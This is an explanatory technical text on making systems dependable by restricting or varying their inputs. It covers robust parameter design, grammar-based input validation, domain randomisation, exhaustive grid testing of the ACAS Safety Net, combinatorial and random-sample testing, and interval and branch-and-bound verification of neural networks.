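The screw sorter's output should depend on the type of screw but not on the lighting, so its hood must block changes in light without hiding the differences between screws. Ashby's discussion of air conditioners suggests a way to check whether the hood blocks the light. With a good air conditioner and the blinds down, a person inside cannot tell how hot it is outdoors. Similarly, if someone can tell from the sorter's photographs whether it is day or night, the hood is letting in light.

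### Reducing sensitivity instead of variation

In the 1950s, the Japanese company Ina Tile bought a $2 million kiln from West Germany and found that its tiles came out in very different sizes (Mullins, 1991). If uneven temperature was the cause, the company could have made the kiln's temperature more even or found a clay whose size depended less on temperature. The case often appears in writing about the engineer Genichi Taguchi, whose *robust parameter design* is a method for finding changes like the new clay, which make the output less sensitive to an input that still varies.

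Asilahijani, Steiner and MacKay (2009), in *Reducing Variation in an Existing Process with Robust Parameter Design*, express the choice as a formula:

sd(Y) = √(b² × sd(Z)² + sd(R)²)

Here sd is the standard deviation, Y is the output, Z is the varying input, b is the slope relating Y to Z, and R is the effect of everything else. This is essentially Ku's formula for independent inputs, except that the designer can change the slope. In their model, the slope equals b₁ + b₃x, where x is a setting such as the percentage of an additive in the clay. The designer looks for a value of x that brings the slope closer to zero.

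Suppose a tile's length changes by 0.1 mm per degree, the kiln's temperature has a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and all other causes contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 mm to the length. If b₃ is −0.01, each 1% of additive reduces the effect of temperature by 0.01 mm per degree, so adding 5% halves it to 0.05 mm per degree.

| Change | Contribution of temperature | Standard deviation of length |
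|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 mm | 1.00 mm |
| More even kiln (4 degrees) | 0.4 mm | 0.72 mm |
| New clay (slope 0.05) | 0.4 mm | 0.72 mm |
| Both | 0.2 mm | 0.63 mm |

Halving the slope has the same effect as halving the temperature's standard deviation, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper. Neither can bring the total below 0.6 mm. Asilahijani and colleagues therefore advise looking for the dominant cause before starting. If an input contributes as much as all the other causes combined, eliminating its effect cuts the output's standard deviation by only about 30%. If it contributes half as much as the others combined, the reduction is about 10%.

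They also discuss a factory that heat-treated gears for rear-wheel-drive vehicles. The gears distorted by different amounts, partly depending on which way up they sat in the furnace, but the factory needed both orientations to maintain production. Its engineers tried 16 combinations of five settings, such as the temperature of the quenching oil, and measured eight gears for each. With the most consistent combination, the standard deviation of the distortion was 5.1 units, and gears in the two orientations differed by 9 units on average. With the least consistent, the standard deviation was 12.0 and the average difference was about 21. Repeating the experiment would probably show a smaller gap between these two combinations, since they are the extremes of 16 small samples. The engineers also sorted the gears by initial tooth size, which added substantially to the cost, and then found that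 tooth size was unimportant.

Sometimes no setting reduces the effect of an input, so engineers have to control the input itself. PCI Magazine's *Parameter Design Advocated by Taguchi (Two-Array)* describes parts stored in a warehouse, where storage time and temperature both affected the result. The company could not change the storage time, but it could control the temperature. At the higher of the two temperatures tested, storage time apparently made little difference, so holding the warehouse at that temperature would also reduce the effect of storage time.

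ReliaWiki's *Robust Parameter Design* explains that tightening tolerances raises the cost, so in Taguchi's sequence engineers look for less sensitive settings first and tighten tolerances only if quality is still too low. That order makes sense when the aim is a consistent product, but someone who needs to test or prove how a system behaves may prefer to restrict the inputs first, because a less sensitive design has just as many possible inputs. Its smaller Lipschitz constant does let each test cover more of the inputs near the one tested.

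### Defining valid messages with a grammar

A program can reliably reject malformed data only if someone has defined what well-formed data look like. *Language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that many security holes arise because programmers write their own partial checks and then assume that whatever passes them is valid. Attackers look for invalid inputs that pass these checks.

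Consider a date field on a booking form. If users can type anything, 03/04/2026 might mean 3 April or 4 March. A simple grammar removes the ambiguity:

```
date  = year "-" month "-" day
year  = four digits
month = 01 to 12
day   = 01 to 31
```

A ten-character date field with a four-digit year, a month from 01 to 12, a day from 01 to 31 and fixed separators permits 10,000 × 12 × 31 = 3,720,000 strings. Without these restrictions, the field could hold about 6 × 10¹⁹ strings of ordinary keyboard characters. Excluding impossible dates, such as 30 February, reduces the 3,720,000 to 3,652,425. Also restricting the year to 2000 to 2099 leaves 36,525.

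LangSec also implies that the program should check the whole input before acting on any of it. If the booking program starts looking up rooms as soon as it has read the year and month, it has already acted by the time it finds that the rest of the field is a database command.

Sassaman and colleagues recommend the simplest grammar that serves the purpose. Computer scientists rank grammars by how much memory a parser (the part of a program that reads and interprets input) needs to recognise valid inputs. A more complex grammar needs a more powerful parser, and an attacker who finds a fault in the parser may be able to use that power. Complexity also makes it harder to prove that two parsers interpret the same input in the same way.

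| Class of grammar | What the parser needs | Example | Can a program always decide whether two grammars accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of internal states | The date field | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack of unlimited depth, with at most one possible move at each step | Correctly nested brackets | Yes |
| Context-free in general | A stack, with a choice of moves | Text that reads the same backwards | No |
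| Context-sensitive | Working memory in proportion to the input's length | A body of any length, preceded by its length | No |
| Unrestricted | Unlimited memory | Programs that eventually stop | No, and it may be impossible to decide whether a single input is valid |

For regular grammars, a finite search can prove that two parsers agree. Suppose one date parser has 12 internal states and another has 15. Together they can be in at most 12 × 15 = 180 combinations of states. A program can visit every combination that some input leads to and check whether one parser would accept the input while the other would reject it. If it finds no such combination, the parsers agree on every input.

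A stack can grow without limit, so that search might never finish. Another method can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars describe the same inputs, but no method can do this for every pair of context-free grammars. Checking a filter is harder still, because even with deterministic context-free grammars, no program can always decide whether the system behind the filter accepts everything the filter lets through.

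These results concern grammars rather than code. To rely on them, a team has to generate its parsers from the grammars or prove that its handwritten parsers follow them.

A message header can easily make a format complex. Many headers state the length of the body, so one part of the message determines the structure of another. Sassaman and colleagues place such formats in the context-sensitive class or above. Suppose the header gives a length of 5, but 12 characters come before the end marker. A parser that uses the length and one that looks for the marker will start the next message in different places. The designer can avoid this by giving every body the same length, or by capping the length at, say, 99 characters and rejecting any message whose stated length doesn't match the marker's position. The cap makes the set of valid messages finite, so the grammar is regular and the parser only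 has to count down from 99 or less.

Two parsers can also accept the same input and read it differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attack on the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The attacker requests a certificate for a name that consists of PayPal's web address followed by a null character and the attacker's domain. The issuing authority reads the whole name and approves it because it ends in the attacker's domain. Some browsers treat the null character as the end of the text, so they accept the certificate as PayPal's. If both parsers had enforced a grammar that permits only letters, digits, hyphens and dots, both would have rejected the name.

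A grammar can cover only part of the format it describes. Databases receive instructions in a language called SQL, and attackers sometimes insert their own SQL through a web form. Dejector, a tool from 2005, starts with a list of queries that an application legitimately sends and reduces the database's grammar to the rules needed to produce them. It then blocks any query with a different structure, even a legitimate one. Because Dejector uses the database's own parser, Dejector's developers must keep up with each new version of that parser.

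Strictness also makes it harder for different programs to work together, because strict programs reject harmless messages from slightly faulty software. The early internet followed Jon Postel's advice to "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that this helped programs communicate, but they argue that it made parsers inconsistent and therefore less secure. They support this argument with theory and known attacks, but they did not measure how much safer strict systems are. A grammar also checks only the form of an input, so it accepts a valid date even if the customer meant a different one.

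### Training on varied inputs

*Domain randomisation* is the opposite of restriction, because builders deliberately vary the training inputs so that the system learns to handle the variation. Robotics researchers adopted it because systems trained on simulated images, which are cheap to produce, often fail on real ones. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, and a robot used it to pick things up from a cluttered scene. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the network might handle the real world as one more variation. Sadeghi and Levine used the technique for navigation the same year, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer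 in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026).

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes domain randomisation mathematically. An image o(x, e) depends on a relevant property x, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant property e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over many random combinations of x and e, which encourages the network to ignore e if the correct answer does not depend on it. Domain randomisation is therefore the learned counterpart of changing the clay, because e still varies but has less effect on the output. It can also discard useful information. If the factory randomised screw colours, for example, the sorter would learn to ignore the difference between brass and steel.

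Recent results are mostly positive but differ on what to vary. *VLK* (2026) trained a humanoid robot's controller on simulated images. In tests with varied lighting and camera, the robot walked successfully in 41% of trials when neither had been randomised in training and in 90% when both had. Randomising only the lighting gave 87%, and randomising only the camera gave 48%. The tests were also simulated and varied the same two factors as the training, so they provide little evidence of how the controller would perform in a real building.

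*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) included tests on real robots. Varying any one of five factors improved the success rate: background, lighting, objects on the table, table height and camera position. Camera position and table height helped most, while background and lighting had fairly modest effects on their own. Varying all five together worked best. The most useful factors probably depend on the task and on how the simulator differs from the place where the robot will work.

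Randomisation does not always help. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied fewer parameters than an earlier project but over wider ranges, which made training easier to adjust. Varying the actuator gains, which set how strongly the motors respond to errors, had no clear benefit and did not improve success on the real robot. In simulation, controllers trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well.

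Too much variation can also reduce performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a controller trained across very different conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so move slowly or imprecisely even under normal conditions. Training on unrealistic combinations of parameters can also make it ignore things that matter.

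Domain randomisation comes with few mathematical guarantees. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that every known limit on the difference between simulated and real performance assumes a finite set of possible actions or something stricter. Most robot controllers, including the one the paper trains to balance a pole on a moving cart, choose actions from a continuous range.

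*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the technique outside robotics, to language models that operate software tools. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text and mechanical errors with temporary software errors.

### Choosing and combining the strategies

Restriction is usually better when the builder controls the place where the system runs, or when someone needs complete tests or a proof. Varied training is better when other people control the conditions, as when a household robot has to work around furniture and lighting that its maker didn't choose. Varied training is also better when restriction would make the product useless, provided the builder can simulate or collect the relevant variation and accept a statistical claim about performance.

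Hooding the lamp and bolting the camera in place reduces the number of cases to test, because lighting and camera position vary less. Training on more varied images does not reduce that number. Neither approach deals with a factor that nobody has thought of.

Calibrating a simulator and randomising it work well together. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), practitioners usually first calibrate the simulator against the real equipment, so that the randomised versions cover what happens in practice. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly recommends measuring the robot's important properties as accurately as is practical, then randomising whatever remains uncertain.

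For the screw sorter, this could mean using the hood to keep the lamp's brightness within 5% of its target and training on images that vary by 10%. The wider training range gives some protection if the lamp drifts, but the tests need to cover only the specified 5%. The factory can also compare its training range with the photographs it takes in use. Adaptive domain randomisation does this during training, using real data to adjust how much the simulator varies.

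## Testing a restricted set of inputs

Restricting a system's inputs reduces the work of testing it, by an amount that depends on the kind of testing. A tester can try every input, every combination of values for a few parameters at a time, or a random sample of inputs. Trying every input requires a domain small enough to list and the correct output for each input. Testing combinations requires only a list of parameters with a few values each. Random sampling works for a domain of any size, but it supports only a statistical claim, and only if the sample resembles the inputs the system receives in use.

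### Testing every input

A computer can run the screw sorter on 10⁵ photographs in a fraction of a second, but collecting those photographs at one per second would take about 28 hours. The photographs need no separate labeling step, because whoever puts a screw under the camera knows its type. In many other tasks, such as reading medical scans, an expert would have to label each example.

Aircraft collision avoidance is an unusual case in which a complete set of answers already exists. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and its designers intend it to replace the current system, TCAS II. It uses a large lookup table that holds a score for every piece of advice the system could give, for each combination of positions, speeds and previous advice. The system gives the advice with the highest score. Engineers calculate the scores in advance from a mathematical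 model of how encounters unfold.

The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports a thousandfold reduction in memory with comparable performance in simulation. But the network may still give wrong advice in some encounters.

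In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, found those errors by testing the network at every point of a grid. They used two simplified open-source systems published by Julian and Kochenderfer (2019). HCAS advises the pilot to turn left or right, and VCAS, called VerticalCAS in DLR's coverage study, to climb or descend.

HCAS consists of 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five possible previous advisories. Each subsystem has its own network, whose three inputs are the other aircraft's distance (32 values), bearing (41) and relative heading (41). That gives 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 grid points per subsystem. VCAS has nine subsystems, one for each possible previous advisory. Their inputs are relative altitude (65 values), the two aircraft's vertical speeds (39 each) and time to closest approach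 (41), which gives 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 grid points per subsystem.

The researchers built a *Safety Net* for each system as follows.

1. Train a network on the reference table's advice at every grid point.
2. Run the trained network at every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, with the correct advice, in a small table of exceptions.

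In operation, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the table of exceptions. It uses the network only if the point isn't there. The combined system therefore agrees with the reference table at every grid point however poor the network is, although a worse network needs more exceptions.

Machine-learning engineers normally hold back some data to check how a network performs on new examples. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same points because the grid has no others. They argue that testing every point meets several of EASA's verification objectives, whatever the network's design.

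### Design choices and memory

The network's design affects how much memory the system needs. Christensen and colleagues compared networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers, 25 to 200 nodes per layer and three activation functions (the non-linear step at each node). They also compared training a network to reproduce every score with training it only to pick the best advice. They trained each of the resulting 120 designs five times per subsystem.

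Networks with 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Larger layers helped little and made the results vary more between training runs. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, left the fewest exceptions. Training smaller networks only to pick the best advice typically cut the exceptions at least tenfold. The designs the researchers recommend reproduce at least 97% of the table's decisions.

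| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Final network design | 3 layers of 100 nodes | 5 layers of 100 nodes |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The HCAS total is about 860 times smaller than 4 GiB, and the VCAS total is about 18 times smaller. Both would fit on current aircraft computers.

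This comparison overstates how much space the networks save, because the 4 GiB figure is for ACAS X, not the smaller grids of HCAS and VCAS. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, which is less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB, which would still be only a modest saving over a plain list. On grids this small, most of the reduction seems to come from covering fewer situations and storing one piece of advice for each situation instead of a score for every option.

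### Limits of the grid test

Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point. The grid for relative altitude has a point every 25 feet when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other, but only every 1,000 feet beyond 3,000 feet. Bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of almost 1,600 feet.

For these encounters, the original tables instead *interpolate*, blending the scores of neighbouring grid points according to how close each one is. Suppose "climb" scores 10 and "descend" scores 8 at one point, while at the next point they score 2 and 9. For an encounter 40% of the way from the first point to the second, the blended scores are 6.8 for "climb" and 8.4 for "descend", so the original system would advise the pilot to descend. The Safety Net would round to the first point and advise the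 pilot to climb.

Neither answer is necessarily wrong, because interpolation is also an approximation. But the guarantee of agreement covers only the grid points, and Christensen and colleagues leave the inputs between those points to future work. They describe an earlier Safety Net whose builders used proofs to check agreement throughout 304,000 small boxes of inputs, though only for one pair of aircraft speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

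Agreement with the reference table also doesn't guarantee safety. If the table came from a model in which pilots react faster than they really do, the Safety Net would reproduce the resulting bad advice.

The grids cover only part of what the aviation standards require. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for the full system covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. HCAS also covers distances only up to 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 feet in the standard. VCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard.

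With similar spacing, Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full standards would need about 1.2 billion points per horizontal subsystem and 130 million per vertical one. Testing that many points is still possible. HCAS took about 20 microseconds per input on a workstation, so 1.2 billion inputs would take just under seven hours. Storing the exceptions would be harder. If the networks still got 0.35% of the points wrong, each horizontal subsystem would have 4.2 million exceptions. Even at 13 bytes per exception, forty subsystems would need about 2.2 GB, over four times the memory of the flight management computer.

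### Testing combinations of values

Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. The device has 10²⁰ possible settings, but most budgets allow only a few hundred tests.

*Combinatorial testing* relies on the fact that a few input values together are often enough to trigger a fault. For example, a microwave oven might fail whenever its power is set to "High" and its timer to 20 minutes. Any test with both settings reveals the fault, whatever the other settings are.

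In *t-way testing*, every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. A list of tests with this property is called a *covering array*. The one below covers all pairs of values (t = 2) for a screw sorter with four parameters of three values each.

| Test | Finish | Length | Lamp | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steel | Short | Dim | 0° |
| 2 | Steel | Medium | Normal | 45° |
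| 3 | Steel | Long | Bright | 90° |
| 4 | Brass | Short | Normal | 90° |
| 5 | Brass | Medium | Bright | 0° |
| 6 | Brass | Long | Dim | 45° |
| 7 | Black | Short | Bright | 45° |
| 8 | Black | Medium | Dim | 90° |
| 9 | Black | Long | Normal | 0° |

A complete test would need 3⁴ = 81 photographs, but these nine contain every pair of values. If the sorter misreads all brass screws under a bright lamp, test 5 will reveal it. The nine tests will miss an error that affects only long brass screws under a bright lamp, because they include only a third of the possible three-way combinations.

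With k parameters of v values each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations of t values to cover, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from k. Each test covers C(k, t) of them, so covering them all takes at least vᵗ tests. For Kuhn and colleagues' device, covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool's test set did so with 180. Covering all four-way combinations takes at least 10,000 tests and perhaps 20,000 in practice.

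The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so reducing the number of values per parameter helps most. If a narrower range leaves five values per parameter instead of ten, the minimum for four-way testing falls from 10,000 tests to 625. Removing ten of the 20 parameters instead would leave the minimum at 10,000, although it would cut the number of tests needed to cover every combination by a factor of ten billion.

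### How many factors trigger a fault

Combinatorial testing is useful only if faults really do depend on few parameters. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence from several kinds of software:

- For medical devices, 109 recall reports gave enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions.
- In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.
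- In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

They also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system, and again no failure needed more than six conditions. They therefore suggest testing all four-way to six-way combinations, depending on how reliable the system must be. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that in several studies, four-way to six-way tests found all the faults that exhaustive testing had found, but warns that this does not guarantee the same result for other systems.

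Another 233 medical recalls lacked the detail needed for analysis. Complex failures may be harder to describe, so the analyzed recalls may underrepresent them. The method may work less well when a fault depends on the order of events. For continuous inputs, a tester has to divide each range into classes and assume that the system behaves the same way for every value in a class.

A covering array also includes only the values that testers listed. Kuhn and colleagues note that a single condition triggered the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which flew with a greater horizontal velocity than Ariane 4. Testing every combination of Ariane 4's velocities with other conditions would not have revealed the problem.

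### Combinations in neural networks

These findings probably don't carry over to neural networks. Ordinary programs often contain explicit conditions, such as "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2" in NIST's example, and a mistake in one involves only the parameters it mentions. A network has no such conditions, and its output can depend on all the input numbers together.

Choosing the parameters is also harder. If a covering array were built from the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, most of the resulting images would look like random noise. Testers therefore usually vary conditions such as blur or brightness, which they have to divide into a few levels.

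Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many failures such tests miss. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question's text in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 20 × 20 = 400 combinations per question. This was few enough to test them all and see what a smaller set would have missed.

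The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under every alteration applied alone, but gave a wrong answer to between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination of alterations. Fewer than 0.6% of all their answers to these questions under combined alterations were wrong, so an average would have hidden the problem.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. For the covering arrays, they treated the type and strength of each alteration as four factors and covered every pair of values. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

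| Combinations tested | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Those on which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

Covering all pairs was better than choosing at random, but it missed almost half the vulnerable questions. Tests with strong alterations can also miss a failure that weaker ones cause. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" to one question in all 25 tests at maximum strength. It changed its answer to "Brown" when Wan and Wang combined a slight blur with a few characters altered to resemble scanning errors, although it had answered correctly with each alteration alone.

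These results don't strictly contradict Kuhn and colleagues, because four factors are within their limit of six. But covering all four factors means running all 400 combinations, so the method saves no tests. The assumption that values in a class behave alike also seems to fail, since the same alterations can cause an error on one question but not another.

When Wan and Wang reran the cases that the Qwen models had failed, the models failed about 90% of them again, so chance does not explain most of the failures. The models were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

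Average performance is easier to predict from tests of small combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested five image and text classifiers on altered inputs. If alterations acted independently, a classifier that was right 90% of the time under one alteration and 80% under another would be right 72% of the time under both. Real alterations can interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results of tests with one or two alterations and used it to predict accuracy under three or four. Its average error over the combinations was below 7%. The largest error was about 11 percentage points, for a region in which all three alterations were fairly strong and none of the combinations had been used in training.

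Testing small combinations may therefore be enough to support a claim about average accuracy, but not a claim that a particular input is safe under every permitted condition.

Other researchers have applied combinatorial testing to a network's internal activity. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) counts the combinations of artificial neurons that tests activate. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), this can take a lot of computation for large networks. Wan and Wang also cite evidence that activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more defects.

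### Testing a random sample

A random sample can limit the failure rate even when nobody can list the inputs or agree on the parameters. Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of the inputs it receives in use. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough inputs to make this chance at most 5%:

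(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For example, if the sorter gets 3,000 randomly chosen screws right, the factory can claim with 95% confidence that the sorter's error rate is below 0.1%. The 95% confidence level means that a sorter with an error rate of 0.1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this sorter has a 95% probability of meeting the target.

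The formula doesn't depend on the size of the input domain, so restricting the inputs doesn't reduce the sample needed for a given p. Restricting them can still make the system more likely to pass and a representative sample easier to collect.

The number of tests required becomes very large when failures must be very rare. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one test, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death.

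That is the most favourable case, because if one death occurred during the test, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test would need about 11 billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Testing claims about less severe events takes far less driving. A fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that such injuries are no more frequent than with human drivers.

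These figures assume that the system stays the same. If engineers change the software after 200 million miles, they need a separate argument that the earlier miles still count. Repeated attempts also weaken the claim. A sorter with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-screw test, so if a factory tests 14 such sorters, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

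### When the sample differs from use

The 3/p formula applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose all 3,000 tested screws were clean, but 1% of the screws in use are oily and the sorter gets 20% of the oily ones wrong. Oily screws alone then cause an error rate of 0.2%, twice the limit given by the formula. If the tester had sampled from the factory's real mix, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 screws would have been about 0.25%.

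For the same reason, 275 million miles on dry motorways would not support a claim about driving in rain. Cars that fail on every wet road could still complete the test without a failure.

A test still limits how high the failure rate can be if the proportions of inputs change but no new kinds appear. If no input becomes more than r times as common as in the sample, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of r. For example, if the test showed an error rate below 0.1% on the factory's real mix of screws, and no type of screw then becomes more than five times as common, the rate stays below 0.5%. But if a new kind of screw arrives, r has no limit, because that screw had a frequency of zero in the test. Keeping out new kinds of input is therefore more important than keeping the proportions exactly the same.

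A system with a low average error rate can also fail often in rare conditions. To show an error rate below 0.1% in each condition separately, the tester needs about 3,000 inputs per condition. Restricting the inputs does reduce the sampling needed for this stronger claim. The hood and bolted camera fixed four of the ten parameters and left 15,625 cells, which would require about 47 million photographs. The original 9,765,625 cells would require about 29 billion.

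Restricting a system's inputs can also make it harder to compare with people. Kalra and Paddock's figure uses the death rate for all vehicles on all roads, and they note that excluding motorcycles would lower that rate and so increase the test miles required. The same would apply to a car that drives only on the safest roads. If the death rate for human drivers on those roads were half the overall rate, the car would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is at least as safe as they are.

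## Proving properties over a bounded region of inputs

DLR's grid test covered only the grid points, but a proof can cover every input in a region. The proof needs an exact description of both the trained network and the region. The developer already has the network's description, because a network is a long calculation. Restricting the inputs makes the region smaller, which usually makes a proof easier to find.

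### The verification query

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the problem in terms of a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. A *verifier* is a program that tries to decide whether

P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) for every input x

P usually sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, so the region is a box. Q states which outputs are acceptable. For a heating controller, P might limit the room temperature to between 15 and 25 degrees and the outdoor temperature to between −10 and 20, while Q requires the heater to stay below 80% power. An input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q is a *counterexample*. One counterexample disproves the property, and to prove it, the verifier has to show that none exists.

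A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proven, and *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every property it is given. The two qualities are separate, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but decides nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a French verifier whose developers claim it is both sound and complete for networks that use ReLU. Deciding a property may take years, though, so users set a time limit, and even a complete verifier can stop without an answer.

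### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = a − b

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≥ −0.5. *Interval bound propagation* calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity in turn, from the inputs to the output.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.
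2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible y is the lowest a minus the highest b, or 0 − 1 = −1. The highest is 2 − 0 = 2.

These limits are correct, but they don't prove that y ≥ −0.5, even though the property is true. When x₁ is at least x₂, y equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise, b is zero and y equals x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, and the true range of y is 0 to 2.

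The method gave a lower limit of −1 by combining a = 0 with b = 1. No input produces both, because a is 0 only when both inputs are 0, while b is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Intervals do not record that a and b depend on the same inputs.

If the equipment around the network keeps both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the same steps give a range of 0.6 to 1.2 for y. The true range is 0.8 to 1.2, so the lower limit is 0.2 too low instead of 1. In a network with many layers, the errors tend to accumulate because each layer's limits are used to calculate the next layer's, so starting from a narrow region matters more.

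*Linear bound propagation* reduces the error by keeping formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of plain intervals. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, their sum is never negative, so a is exactly x₁ + x₂. For b, the verifier can use a straight line that never falls below ReLU over the range −1 to 1, which gives b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Subtracting this from a gives

y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y ≥ −0.5, which proves the property. On the narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.7, which is closer to the true minimum of 0.8 than the interval method's 0.6.

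### Branch and bound

Intervals alone can also prove the property if the verifier first divides the square of possible inputs into quarters.

| x₁ | x₂ | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 |

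The lower limit is at least −0.5 in every quarter, so the property holds on the whole square.

*Branch and bound* applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier calculates bounds for a region and is finished with that region if they prove the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the region and repeats these steps on each piece. Proving the stricter property y ≥ −0.1 would take up to four successive splits, down to squares with a side of 1/16. The verifier would calculate bounds for 61 squares in all, compared with 256 in a uniform grid of the smallest squares.

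Splitting inputs works well only when there are few of them. Halving the range of every input makes 32 boxes for ACAS Xu's five inputs, but about 10⁹²⁵ for the pixel values of a small colour image. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks but splits larger ReLU networks by neuron. In the example, that means treating the case where x₁ − x₂ is positive separately from the case where it isn't. Within each case the network is linear, either 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂, so its minimum is easy to find.

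Splitting by neuron can prove that y ≥ 0, but splitting the inputs with interval bounds never can, because the lower bound for every square along the edge x₂ = 0 is slightly below zero. A ReLU network has a finite number of neurons, so splitting by neuron produces a finite number of cases, and a verifier that checks them all can be complete.

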